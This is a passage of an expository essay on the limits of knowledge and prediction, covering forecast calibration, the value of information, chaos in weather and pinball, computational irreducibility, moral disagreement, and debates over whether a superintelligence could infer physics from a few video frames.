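$$\text{mean squared error}=\text{miscalibration}-\text{resolution}+r(1-r)$$

Here r is the share of days on which it rains, so the last term is 0.21. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. The first has no resolution and an error of 0.21, while the second has a resolution of 0.12 and an error of 0.09. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) argues that calibration and resolution characterise accurate forecasts of all types.

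The hospital should therefore count probabilities as answers only if they are calibrated and have enough resolution for the decisions that depend on them.

### When more accuracy stops mattering

A forecast can be accurate without being useful. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguishes a forecast's quality, which is how well it matches what happens, from its value, which is how much it benefits people making decisions. (He also asks whether forecasters report what they really believe, which the scoring rule above encourages.)

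Decision theorists measure the value of a perfect answer by comparing how well a person would do on average if she learned it before deciding with how well she would do without it. If x is the unknown fact and U(a, x) is how good the result of action a would be, then

$$\text{value of information}=E\big[\max_a U(a,x)\big]-\max_a E\big[U(a,x)\big]$$

Ann and Carol are each 99% sure that the bank will open on Saturday. Ann plans to come back then, so knowing for certain would help her only in the 1% of cases in which the bank is closed. She would then queue today, which costs £10, instead of losing £20, so the information is worth 1% of £10, or 10p. Carol plans to queue today. In 99% of cases, the information would save her the £10 cost of queuing, so it is worth £9.90 to her. Although she has £10,000 at stake, she shouldn't pay more than £9.90 for the information, because queuing already protects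 her from that loss.

More accuracy stops mattering when it can't change the decision. Suppose a doctor will order a biopsy if the chance of cancer is above 5%. If a system estimates 20%, she knows enough, and correcting the estimate to 21.3% wouldn't change her decision. But if the system estimates 6% and might be off by 2 percentage points, a better estimate could spare the patient a biopsy. The tolerable error is therefore smaller near the threshold for the decision.

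In a 1966 article reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), Howard calculates the value of information for a company bidding on a contract. In his example, scaled here to pounds, the company's cost of doing the work is equally likely to be any amount from £0 to £960,000. The company wins the contract if it bids less than its lowest rival, whose bid is equally likely to be any amount from £0 to £1,920,000, regardless of the company's cost. Without further information, the company's best bid is £1,200,000.

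| What the company learns before bidding | Average profit | Gain from learning it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £270,000 | |
| Its own cost | £280,000 | £10,000 |
| The lowest rival bid | £540,000 | £270,000 |
| Both | £560,000 | £290,000 |

Knowing the rival bid is so valuable because the company can then bid just below it, or stay out if the price is too low. A company that knows only its own cost can adjust its bid a little, but still has to guess whether it will win. Howard concludes that the value of perfect information is an upper limit on the value of any real investigation. This company shouldn't pay accountants more than £10,000 to estimate its costs, however accurate they are.

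The hospital could use values like these as weights, but coverage adds up the weights of separate questions, which can be misleading when the value of one answer depends on whether another is known. Learning both facts is worth £290,000, which is £10,000 more than the sum of their separate values. The total can also be less than the sum. If either of two blood tests would settle a diagnosis, the second adds nothing once the doctor has the result of the first. One remedy is to combine such questions into a single question, such as "What should the company bid?"

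Comparing values between people is also hard. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* lists three measures: the expected gain in money, the expected gain in utility, and the most a person should pay for the information. It advises against using expected gain in utility for comparisons across decisions when attitudes to risk matter. But what people would pay depends partly on how much money they have, so the third measure would tend to give a poor patient's questions less weight than a rich patient's.

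None of these measures helps much with questions people ask out of curiosity. Someone who wants to know how the universe began may have no decision to make, so the only way to learn how precise an answer she needs is to ask her.

### Errors that nobody can predict

To measure coverage, a tester must know the right answers or at least be able to recognise them. A different standard compares a system with the people who might want to correct it. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, calls an agent epistemically efficient relative to you in a domain if you can't predict which way its estimates will err.

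Such an agent needn't know how many hydrogen atoms are in a star. The Sun contains very roughly 10⁵⁷, so an estimate off by a millionth of 1% would still be wrong by about 10⁴⁹ atoms. But you shouldn't be able to predict that the agent will overestimate the number by 10%. If you could reason your way to that conclusion, so could the agent, and it would lower its estimate. Arbital compares this to the prices of heavily traded shares, which are sometimes badly wrong, although hardly anyone can reliably predict when they will be corrected.

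Full coverage of a fixed list doesn't make a system efficient. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a program with a calculator and a database of answers, which can give the chemical symbol for gold and add 3 and 8, but replies "I don't know" to everything else. Its coverage of its own list is 1. If we changed its default reply to "zero", its coverage would still be 1, but anyone could predict that it would underestimate the number of atoms in a star. A system with full coverage can also have a predictable bias on the list itself. If it overstates every distance by 1%, all its answers are within a 5% tolerance, but anyone who notices the pattern can improve on them.

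Conversely, a system can be efficient relative to all of humanity without having full coverage. Suppose a company has lost the only copy of the random 4,096-bit key to its archive, and a system estimates that each bit has a 50% chance of being 1. Nobody can predict the direction of its error on any bit, so it is efficient relative to everyone on this subject, but the company still can't open its archive. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* suggests picturing an efficient agent as a machine that looks into the future and picks the output with the best results. It adds that this machine would be strictly more powerful than a real superintelligence, partly because it could produce a 4,096-bit key instantly.

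If an employee found the key in a drawer, she would know which way the system was wrong about every bit, and the system would no longer be efficient relative to her. Efficiency relative to humanity in every domain is therefore extremely demanding if taken literally. For example, anyone who has counted the coins in her pocket can predict the error in an estimate made without counting them, unless the estimate happens to be right.

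A commenter on Arbital tries to prove that any superintelligence would be efficient at everything. The commenter argues that it would correct any bias it knew about and predict its remaining errors better than humans can, so it would already have corrected any error a human could predict. The second premise fails when a human has evidence the system lacks. A nurse who knows that the ward's scales read 2 kg too heavy can predict that a system relying on them will overestimate her patients' weights, however intelligent it is.

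Another commenter objects that efficiency is enough to produce many of the effects people expect from advanced AI but is needed for almost none of them. Economic value, for instance, doesn't suddenly change when a system becomes better than people in every way. Someone replying on the same page defends the concept as a short answer to people who expect a very capable AI to make a mistake they can see themselves. Both points seem right. The hospital could benefit greatly from a system with high coverage even if a nurse can sometimes correct it. But a doctor about to overrule the system needs to ask whether she has noticed something it missed.

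## Important questions that better reasoning cannot settle

The nurse could correct the hospital's system because she had evidence it lacked. For some questions people care about, nobody has the missing evidence, and better reasoning can't replace it. An example is whether it will rain on a couple's outdoor wedding on a Saturday three months from now.

### How far ahead anyone can forecast

The weather is chaotic, which means that small differences in its present state grow exponentially into large ones. Suppose a forecaster's estimate of the present state is off by δ, and errors grow at a rate λ. After a time t, her forecast is off by about

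$$\delta e^{\lambda t}$$

The forecast is no longer good enough when this reaches Δ, the largest error she can tolerate. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the time at which this happens:

$$T=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

If Δ is so large that she would do just as well by quoting the average for the season, T is the predictability horizon.

Suppose errors double every two days, so that λ = (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. If she starts with an error of 0.1°C and can tolerate 3.2°C, the error has to double five times, which takes ten days. To forecast 20 days further ahead, she needs ten more doublings, so her initial data must be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as precise, with an error of about 0.0001°C. If her customer accepted twice the final error, she would gain only two days.

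A faster computer can reduce errors in the calculation, but it can't make yesterday's thermometer readings more accurate. A deductively omniscient agent with the same readings would face the same limit on how far ahead it could forecast. The Senior Apprentice, who knew the true law of the fish pond and could calculate without limit, was in this position.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, applies the same reasoning to a simpler system. He estimates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round disks on the table. After twelve bounces, the uncertainty has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, so an error the width of an atom becomes one of about 2.4 cm, roughly the size of a disk. Measuring the ball's position a million times more precisely adds fewer than nine bounces. To predict 24 bounces instead of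 12, we would need to know the ball's starting position to within a distance thousands of times smaller than a proton.

### Weather and brains

Heninger's pinball example comes from an investigation by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The investigation's introduction, *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), defines "superintelligence" as a mind with unlimited cognitive ability that still has to obey the laws of physics. Anything such a mind can't do is also impossible for lesser minds. Heninger and Johnson list many sources of initial error, including imprecise instruments, outside disturbances, heat and quantum effects. Some of these can't be eliminated, so they conclude that we can prove there are important things about the future that no intelligence could know.

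The word "prove" is fair for a pinball table, if we accept the assumptions about how the ball moves. It is less clearly fair for the systems people care about most, and Heninger and Johnson say that claims about these are harder to prove. They say that weather simulations become useless after about ten days, when historical averages do better. They report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave either chaotically or non-chaotically. Nobody knows whether a whole brain amplifies atomic-scale uncertainty until it affects what a person does. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, but they don't claim to have shown it.

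AI Impacts' companion page, *Chaos in Humans* (2023), rejects as "clearly false" the strong claim that nobody could predict a person's behaviour far ahead. For example, a woman who speaks Portuguese today will almost certainly still speak it in five years. The page treats the weaker claim, that some human behaviour is chaotic, as the interesting one.

Heninger and Johnson suggest that if people are partly unpredictable, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate them. This seems right for manipulation that depends on exactly how one person will react at each step, but a swindler who emails a million people doesn't need to know which thousand will reply. Heninger and Johnson also suggest that chaos could make it very hard, or even impossible, to copy a brain in an ordinary computer, because a simplified model of a chaotic neuron would soon become inaccurate. The copy would certainly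 drift from the original, but a copy of an accountant could have different thoughts from the original and still be good at accounting.

### Does the weather have a final limit?

According to the horizon formula, better measurements can always extend a forecast, although the precision needed rises steeply. Many meteorologists think that weather forecasts cannot be extended indefinitely in this way. In 1969 Edward Lorenz argued that errors at small scales grow faster than errors at large ones and then spread to larger scales. If so, λ rises as δ falls. Suppose that halving the initial error gains two days, halving it again gains one day, the next halving gains half a day, and so on. Then no number of halvings would gain more than four days in total.

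Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, put the resulting limit at about two weeks and use "butterfly effect" only for this rapid growth from tiny disturbances. Today's forecasts start with errors large enough that ordinary exponential growth matters more, so the formula still describes them reasonably well. The butterfly effect would matter more once initial errors fell to about a tenth of their present size.

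Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, a model that learned to forecast from decades of past weather, to make forecasts from 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020. Each forecast first started from a standard reconstruction of the weather at that moment. Vonich and Hakim then repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to bring the forecast closer to the weather that followed, which they already knew.

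The average error on the tenth day fell by 86%, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, the researchers tuned the forecast over 32 days instead of 14. These forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern remained useful for 27.5 days and were detectably better than the untuned ones for 33. They argue that no starting conditions should have achieved this if the atmosphere became unpredictable after two weeks.

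Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting conditions required knowing the outcome. It is also unclear how much the tuning corrected the weather data and how much it compensated for GraphCast's own mistakes. Someone who had watched a whole game of pinball could adjust the starting position in a slightly faulty simulation until it reproduced the game, and the adjusted position might be further from the truth than the original. The tuned starting conditions reduced GraphCast's error on the fourth day by 62%, but they reduced the error of a different model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21%.

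Using such models to look for the limit has a further problem. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz (2023) introduced disturbances a thousandth of the usual size into Pangu-Weather and into a conventional model built on the equations of physics. The disturbances grew very fast at first in the conventional model, but in Pangu-Weather they grew at almost the same rate as large ones do, and after three days the energy in the differences between forecasts was about 100,000 times too small. Selz and Craig later tested six AI models, including GraphCast, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed fast early growth, but it came from numerical noise, which in some cases disappeared on a different kind of processor.

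In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. Leaving them out apparently improves forecasts of large-scale weather. The researchers trained networks on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them about seven times better than a network given everything, but it had no butterfly effect. Similarly, the version of Pangu-Weather with 24-hour time steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps managed only 2.0 days, although the one-hour version's errors grew more as they do in a physical simulation.

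So GraphCast lacks the process that is supposed to impose the limit. Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts matched the real weather, not just another run of the model, and that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather less than meteorologists have thought. But their later work weakens this reply. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted GraphCast itself instead of the starting conditions, for 36 dates in 2017. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% from adjusting the starting conditions and 80% from adjusting both. A good fit in hindsight therefore doesn't show whether the starting conditions were at fault. Giving the model a separate correction for each day reduced the error by 87%. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure that the 30-day result shows a longer limit.

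The result may still partly reflect how the atmosphere behaves. When the researchers accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast, that model's average error fell by 21%, compared with 14% without this check. We don't yet know whether there is a final limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast, or whether it is nearer two weeks or four. The answer hardly matters to the couple, because their wedding is three months away.

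Forecasters can't get an answer by running an AI weather model for longer, either. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine models for a simulated year. Some runs became numerically unstable, some drifted, and some lost the seasonal cycle.

### Doing without a forecast

The couple can still use weather records to make a good decision. Suppose it rains on one Saturday in ten at that time of year. Hiring a marquee costs £2,000, and they would pay £15,000 to avoid getting wet. Their expected loss from rain without a marquee is £1,500, so they shouldn't hire one. If it rained on one Saturday in five, the expected loss would be £3,000 and they should.

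In the first case, a perfect forecast would still cut their average cost from £1,500 to £200, because they would hire the marquee only if rain was forecast. No amount of intelligence can currently save them that £1,300.

Some useful forecasts fall between detailed predictions and long-run averages. A farmer who wants to know whether next month will be drier than usual, for example, may not need a forecast for any particular afternoon. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the weather, which remain partly predictable from two weeks to two months ahead. The model did about as well as the leading physics-based system and beat it on several measures in weeks five and six.

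But even the statistics of a chaotic system can be unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson point out that the pattern of its behaviour may change unpredictably over time, or depend on how the system started. Insurers have this problem when the frequency of floods changes faster than they can measure it.

Another response to chaos is to avoid it. Heninger argues that if you can't predict what will happen, you can't plan a strategy that works consistently well. A commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* replies that control usually means avoiding hard situations. Good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, hold it still and aim for a ramp that returns it to them. They can get high scores without being able to predict twelve bounces because they seldom let the ball bounce that many times.

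*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* argues that if planning required predicting chaotic systems, humans couldn't plan either, yet they do. This is a good objection to the claim that chaos makes intelligence useless, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know where the ball will be after the twelfth bounce.

Chaos can even make control easier, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect. In 1985 the spacecraft ISEE-3 flew past a comet it was not built to visit, after its controllers redirected it with small burns and five passes of the Moon. However, they were able to track it and correct its course along the way. Steering a chaotic system requires this kind of continued access, much as balancing a broom on your palm requires watching it.

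The horizon formula also gives the longest time, T, that a controller can wait between corrections, if δ is the error left after each correction and Δ is the largest error she can correct. For someone balancing a broom, T is a fraction of a second. Someone who pushes a chaotic system once and then leaves can't expect it to end up where she wanted, especially if other people can still push it. Nobody has a practical way to steer a hurricane, so people on the coast build sea walls and plan evacuations. These work whichever day the hurricane comes, though they cost more than moving one town on one night.

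### Answers that take as long as they take

The physicist Stephen Wolfram describes a different obstacle, which remains even if we know the starting state and the rules exactly. One of his examples is rule 30, a pattern of black and white cells that he discovered with a computer in the 1980s. It starts with one black cell in a row of white ones. To get the next row, we apply the same rule to every cell. Either its left neighbour is black or it isn't, and either the cell or its right neighbour (or both) is black or not. The new cell is black if exactly one of these two conditions holds. Here are the first five rows, with 1 for black, leaving out the white cells on either side:

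```
        1
      1 1 1
    1 1 0 0 1
  1 1 0 1 1 1 1
1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continues with no obvious pattern. The straightforward way to find its millionth cell is to compute all the rows before it, which takes roughly a trillion cell updates. A computer can do that quickly. Finding the 10¹⁵th cell this way takes about 10³⁰ updates, or more than 30,000 years at 10¹⁸ updates per second.

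Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that AI can't answer every scientific question. He regards everything that happens as a computation, and he holds that the computations in nature are often as sophisticated as any that a predictor could perform. The predictor therefore can't systematically jump ahead to the result, and has to do about as much work as the system does. He calls this computational irreducibility.

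He also trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters to continue the patterns produced by a cellular automaton, a system of cells like rule 30. After 32 million examples, it was usually right about the simple regions but only vaguely right about the complicated ones. This illustrates his argument but adds little support, since a small network's failure to find a shortcut doesn't show that none exists. The argument depends on his principle about the sophistication of computations, which is a broad conjecture. Even for rule 30, he was offering a prize in 2019 to anyone who could settle whether finding the nth cell of the middle column must take at least about n steps.

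If he is right, the limit is on computation. A deductively omniscient agent would escape it, because the rule and the first row entail every later row. An ordinary computer can't skip steps, but it may still get through them sooner than the system does. Irreducibility therefore matters only if there are too many steps to finish by the deadline.

Wolfram agrees that irreducible systems contain "pockets" of reducibility, where shortcuts exist. In rule 30, we can prove that every row from the third onwards begins black, black, white, so we know how the 10¹⁵th row begins without computing it. He thinks science has mostly studied such pockets, but he doesn't think all the questions we value lie inside them, because nature forces some questions on us and because mathematics would be easier if we never left the pockets.

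Nobody knows how many of the questions people care about lie outside Wolfram's pockets, where shortcuts exist. Wolfram says there are infinitely many pockets, but that doesn't tell us what share of our questions they cover. (There are infinitely many primes, yet almost all large numbers aren't prime.) People have also been surprised by how many questions lie inside. Simulating how a protein's atoms move as it folds takes an enormous amount of computing, but in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold accurately predicted the final shapes of many proteins without doing so. Biologists usually wanted only the shape, which turned out to have a shortcut. Wolfram's argument is a good reason to doubt that any AI could "solve everything", but it is little help in judging whether an AI could answer a particular question.

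### Facts that left no trace

Past weather is harder to recover than future weather is to forecast, although Laplace thought the intelligence he imagined would see both past and future equally clearly. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained one neural network to forecast the weather and another to reconstruct the previous days' weather from a given day's. The forecasts were useful up to 9.1 days ahead, but the reconstructions only up to 6.5 days back.

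Processes that lose heat or motion make different pasts look alike. A detective who finds a cup of cold tea might want to know whether somebody poured it at 80°C or at 60°C. If the temperature difference between the two cases halves every 20 minutes, it shrinks from 20°C to less than a ten-thousandth of a degree in six hours. She could work backwards from the present temperature, but every 20 minutes she went back would double the error in her measurement. According to most physicists, the information still exists in principle, in the movements of countless molecules in the room and beyond, but she can't collect it, so she can't tell how hot the tea was.

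Sophocles wrote more than 120 plays, of which seven survive complete, and classicists would love to know what was in the lost ones. A brilliant adviser could write a convincing version of a lost play, but a vast number of different plays would fit the surviving evidence equally well. Greater intelligence wouldn't help the adviser tell which one an Athenian audience saw.

However, declaring any particular fact lost is risky. In AD 79 the eruption of Vesuvius carbonised a library of scrolls at Herculaneum, which are too fragile to unroll. In 2024 three students won a prize for using X-ray scans and machine learning to read more than 2,000 characters of one scroll. Events often leave traces in several places, and better methods can find some that nobody knew to look for. This gives historians hope, but no reason to think that every fact they want has left a trace.

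### Opponents with secrets

Some people try not to leave traces. Bea had to learn a prediction to defy it, but an opponent can protect himself without learning it. Suppose a military convoy can take any of ten roads, and the enemy can ambush only one. If the commander rolls a ten-sided die and keeps the result secret, even a superintelligent enemy has only a 10% chance of choosing the right road. In 1928 John von Neumann proved a general version of this result. In any finite two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, each player can guarantee at least a certain average result however well the other plays, though this may require choosing at random.

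The commander has to follow the die. People who try to choose randomly in their heads tend to fall into patterns, such as avoiding their last choice. If he never takes the same road twice running, an enemy who saw the last convoy has a one-in-nine chance of guessing the next road. If he has three favourite roads, her chance rises to at least one in three. A very good predictor would probably find subtler habits. But the die will sometimes send the convoy down a slow road.

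The enemy may not need to predict the route, either. She could bribe somebody who saw the die, put a tracker on a lorry, or blow up the bridges on nine of the roads so that the convoy has to take the tenth. But these methods all require access to the commander's people, vehicles or roads, which he can try to deny her. An adviser that can only reason, however well, has a 10% chance of naming the right road.

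### Whether there is an answer to know

Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. One is 25 and has a 50% chance of surviving with it, and the other is 70 and has an 80% chance. An adviser could supply these figures and point out that, on average, giving the ventilator to the younger patient saves more years of life, while giving it to the older one saves more lives. Two doctors could accept all of this and still disagree about who should get the ventilator.

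David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morality move from what *is* the case to what *ought* to be without explaining how. Many philosophers think no explanation is possible. If they are right, even a deductively omniscient agent that knew every non-moral fact about the two patients couldn't deduce what the hospital should do without a moral premise.

Philosophers disagree about whether any such premises are true. Moral realists think some are true regardless of what anyone believes about them. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that moral claims are false because they refer to objective values, which do not exist. Expressivists think calling an act wrong mainly expresses an attitude towards it. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey of philosophers, about 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism.

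If Mackie was right, an adviser that can't say who ought to get the ventilator isn't ignorant of anything, just as nobody is ignorant of the largest whole number. We would then have to leave the question out when measuring the adviser's coverage, even though people care about it a great deal. If the realists are right, the question has an answer, but it is hard to see how we would check the adviser's answer against it. The couple can wait until Saturday to see whether it rains, but no such test would tell the doctors which patient they should have chosen.

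Better reasoning can still settle much of what people argue about in morality. Many disputes about punishment, for example, depend partly on whether it deters crime. An adviser could also show each doctor what her principle implies in other cases, and one of them might change her mind. On some views, what a person ought to do depends on what she would value after careful reflection, so the adviser could find her answer by helping her reflect. But both doctors might reflect carefully and still disagree, and the adviser would then have to give them different answers or take a side.

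## How the distinction works in arguments about godlike AI

When people call a future AI "godlike", they usually mean that it would have powers like inventing a cheaper ventilator or taking control of a hospital. An AI might be able to do these things even if it couldn't say which patient should get the ventilator. Some people expect such powers because they think a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, would know everything. Others think such powers are impossible because they believe no machine could know everything.

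### The two arguments

The case for godlike AI, put as an argument, runs like this.

1. A superintelligence would draw every consequence of its data.
2. The data settle the questions people care about.
3. So a superintelligence could answer all those questions.

Few people would state the argument so baldly, but some predictions suggest it. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told *60 Minutes* that AI might help to cure all disease within about a decade. The same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that by 2035 people might solve high-energy physics one year and start to colonise space the next. A reader of Kevin Kelly's newsletter quotes a recent paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes cures for all diseases as "realistic and imminent" once superintelligence guides our science. All three predictions could be right even if the argument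 is bad, because AI can also help to run experiments.

The conclusion follows from the premises, because if the answers are among the consequences of the data, anyone who draws every consequence has the answers. But drawing every consequence is deductive omniscience, which no machine can have if its data include rich enough premises. For the conclusion to hold, a superintelligence would only have to find the consequences that answer people's questions, and find them in time, so it could ignore nearly all of arithmetic. Even this is sometimes infeasible, since an encryption key can follow from public information and still take too long to compute, but a believer in godlike AI could admit a few exceptions.

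The premise about data is a bigger problem, because the AI's intelligence gives no reason to believe it. If nobody has ever given a certain drug to a child, the hospital's records may not contain enough information for even a superintelligence to work out what dose a child needs. The premise becomes more plausible if "the data" include whatever the AI could collect before the answer is due. But then whether it is true depends on instruments, budgets and waiting times as well as intelligence, so it may hold for some questions and not others.

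The case against godlike AI is just as short.

1. No machine can be omniscient.
2. Godlike capability requires omniscience.
3. So no machine can have godlike capability.

No machine can be omniscient in any of the three senses, at least if full practical omniscience includes advising the footballer and the goalkeeper at once. The argument therefore depends on the claim that godlike capability requires omniscience. If "godlike" means all-knowing, the claim is true by definition, but the conclusion then leaves open whether a machine could cure most cancers or overthrow a government. If "godlike" means powers of that kind, the claim looks false. The version of Stockfish that lost to AlphaZero had missed consequences of the rules of chess, but it would still have beaten any human.

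The reader who quotes Bostrom makes a version of this mistake. The reader defines an "optimal intelligence" as one that makes every possible logical inference from the available information and no invalid ones, which is more or less deductive omniscience. The reader is right that such an intelligence still couldn't know things for which there is no evidence, and couldn't bypass the scientific method. But this doesn't show that Bostrom's cures are out of reach, because an AI can use the scientific method to look for them.

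### Three frames of a falling apple

The best-known claim about how much a superintelligence could learn from very little data comes from *That Alien Message* (2008), a parable by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. It takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is an Einstein. One night, stars begin to grow brighter or dimmer, one star each second. People record each change as a binary digit and collect 4,194,304 of them in about a month and a half, and then the flickering stops.

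The digits fall into groups of 32, and the pattern roughly repeats after every 512 groups, which suggests a picture with 512 columns and 256 rows. After years of work, two theories survive, one that the picture shows objects in a five-dimensional space and another that it encodes a cellular automaton. Ten years later a second picture arrives. It fits small movements of the five-dimensional objects but looks nothing like what the automaton theory predicted. The third picture, another decade later, shows how the movements are changing and requires a major revision of the physics. The fifth looks almost exactly as people expect.

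The pictures turn out to be frames of a video from the beings who are simulating this Earth. By the seventh frame, after less than four megabytes of data, the physicists have worked out much of the physics of another universe. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using sensory data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, perhaps not as its leading hypothesis but as "a hypothesis under direct consideration". A single frame might be enough if the AI could also see how a blade of grass bends.

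The strength of this claim depends on what "consideration" means. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry that Einstein later used, decades before it had any use in physics. A superintelligence could likewise write down the equations of general relativity while exploring mathematics, without having seen an apple. It would need data only to find out whether that hypothesis is true.

### Evidence in bits

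Suppose a guest has lost a ring in a hotel with 1,024 rooms, and it is equally likely to be in any of them. The manager knows where it is but will answer only yes or no. If the guest asks whether it is in rooms 1 to 512, either answer rules out half the rooms. Nine more questions of this kind will find the ring, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. An answer that rules out half of the remaining equally likely hypotheses provides one bit of evidence, so singling out one of 2ⁿ such hypotheses takes n bits.

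A badly chosen question provides less information. If the guest asks "Is it in room 1?", the answer will almost certainly be "no", which rules out only one room. On average, this question provides about 0.011 bits. Yudkowsky accepts the general limit that one more binary digit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability.

Hypotheses usually start out with different probabilities, and evidence seldom rules any of them out completely. A more general formula compares two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, after some evidence E:

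$$\log_2\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)}=\log_2\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}+\log_2\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}$$

The last term is the number of bits by which E favours H₁ over H₂. If both hypotheses predict E equally well, this term is zero and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same.

Three video frames of an apple, each with a million pixels at 24 bits per pixel, take up 72 million bits before compression. A computer program could state the laws of general relativity in far fewer bits, but the frames may still not contain enough evidence to find those laws. The size of a file doesn't measure how many of its bits favour one theory over another, and most of the 72 million might concern the apple's colour or the pattern on its skin.

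We can estimate how many bits bear on gravity. Compare two explanations of the apple's fall. One is that everything near the ground accelerates downwards at a constant rate. The other is Newton's law, on which the Earth's pull gets slightly stronger as the apple gets closer to the Earth's centre. If R is the Earth's radius, the two predictions differ after a fall of h by about

$$d=\frac{h^2}{3R}$$

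For a fall of one metre, this is about 50 nanometres, or a twentieth of a thousandth of a millimetre. If each measurement of the apple's position has a random error with standard deviation σ, it provides on average

$$\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

With an error of one millimetre, each measurement gives about two billionths of a bit of evidence. Getting ten bits, enough to turn even odds into odds of about 1,000 to 1, would take more than five billion measurements, and their errors would have to average out. Air resistance holds the apple back by far more than 50 nanometres every time, so filming more apples wouldn't remove its effect.

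General relativity is even harder to detect this way. At the Earth's surface, its corrections to Newton are roughly one part in a billion, or about a nanometre over a one-metre fall. Three webcam frames therefore provide essentially no evidence for choosing between Newton and Einstein.

The remaining factor is how probable each theory was beforehand. Yudkowsky's standard for ideal reasoning is Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives it a weight of roughly 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis that is 100 bits longer than its rival needs 100 bits of favourable evidence to become equally probable. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, but Yudkowsky uses it to show how far the theoretical limit is above human performance.

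General relativity is arguably quite simple in this sense, since its central equation is short once we have the right geometry. If so, the AI would treat it as a serious candidate from the start. But the theory's high rank would then come from its mathematical simplicity, and the AI would have considered it just as seriously before seeing the apple.

### Replies from physics and computer science

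In 2023 the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal published a long rebuttal on the discussion site LessWrong. In it, titotal interprets Yudkowsky as claiming that the frames would make Newton's law highly probable and general relativity fairly probable, which is stronger than what he wrote. Much of the rebuttal still matters for the premise about data, because someone who wants an answer needs to know which hypothesis is true, and a long list of candidates that includes it isn't enough.

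titotal points out that a video of two falling apples seems to count against Newton's law. The law implies that the apples attract each other, but they don't visibly move closer as they fall. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons. If no other force acted on them, each would move about a nanometre in ten seconds. (The rebuttal gives a tenth of this distance, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder than the other apple's gravity does.

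To explain the fall by Newton's law, the AI would have to suppose that there is an object outside the picture with more than 10²⁵ times the mass of an apple. It could more simply suppose that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship, or that the ground pulls on everything equally. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in 1798, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kg, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts, and according to the rebuttal, nobody does an experiment like that by accident.

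In the rebuttal, titotal shows a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass, and asks the reader to consider how an AI might deduce general relativity from them. Titotal later reveals that both are computer graphics, and that the software that generated them contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. An AI that confidently inferred general relativity from these pictures would have been wrong about how they were produced.

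Newton drew on more than a falling apple. Historians disagree about whether he could have thought of universal gravity in 1666 after watching an apple fall, as he later claimed. *How a falling apple could have helped Newton discover universal gravity* (2024) addresses the question through a thought experiment from one of his manuscripts. In it, someone fires projectiles from a mountaintop at higher and higher speeds until one circles the Earth, as the Moon does.

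The video doesn't show how gravity changes with distance, but the Moon's orbit does, so one good measurement of the orbit is more useful here than billions of frames of apples. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the apple is, so according to Newton's law it should fall 1/60², or 1/3,600, as far in the same time. An apple falls 4.9 metres in its first second. The Moon should therefore curve away from a straight line by about 1.4 millimetres in a second, and it does. If the Earth pulled equally hard at every distance, the Moon would fall 4.9 metres in that second.

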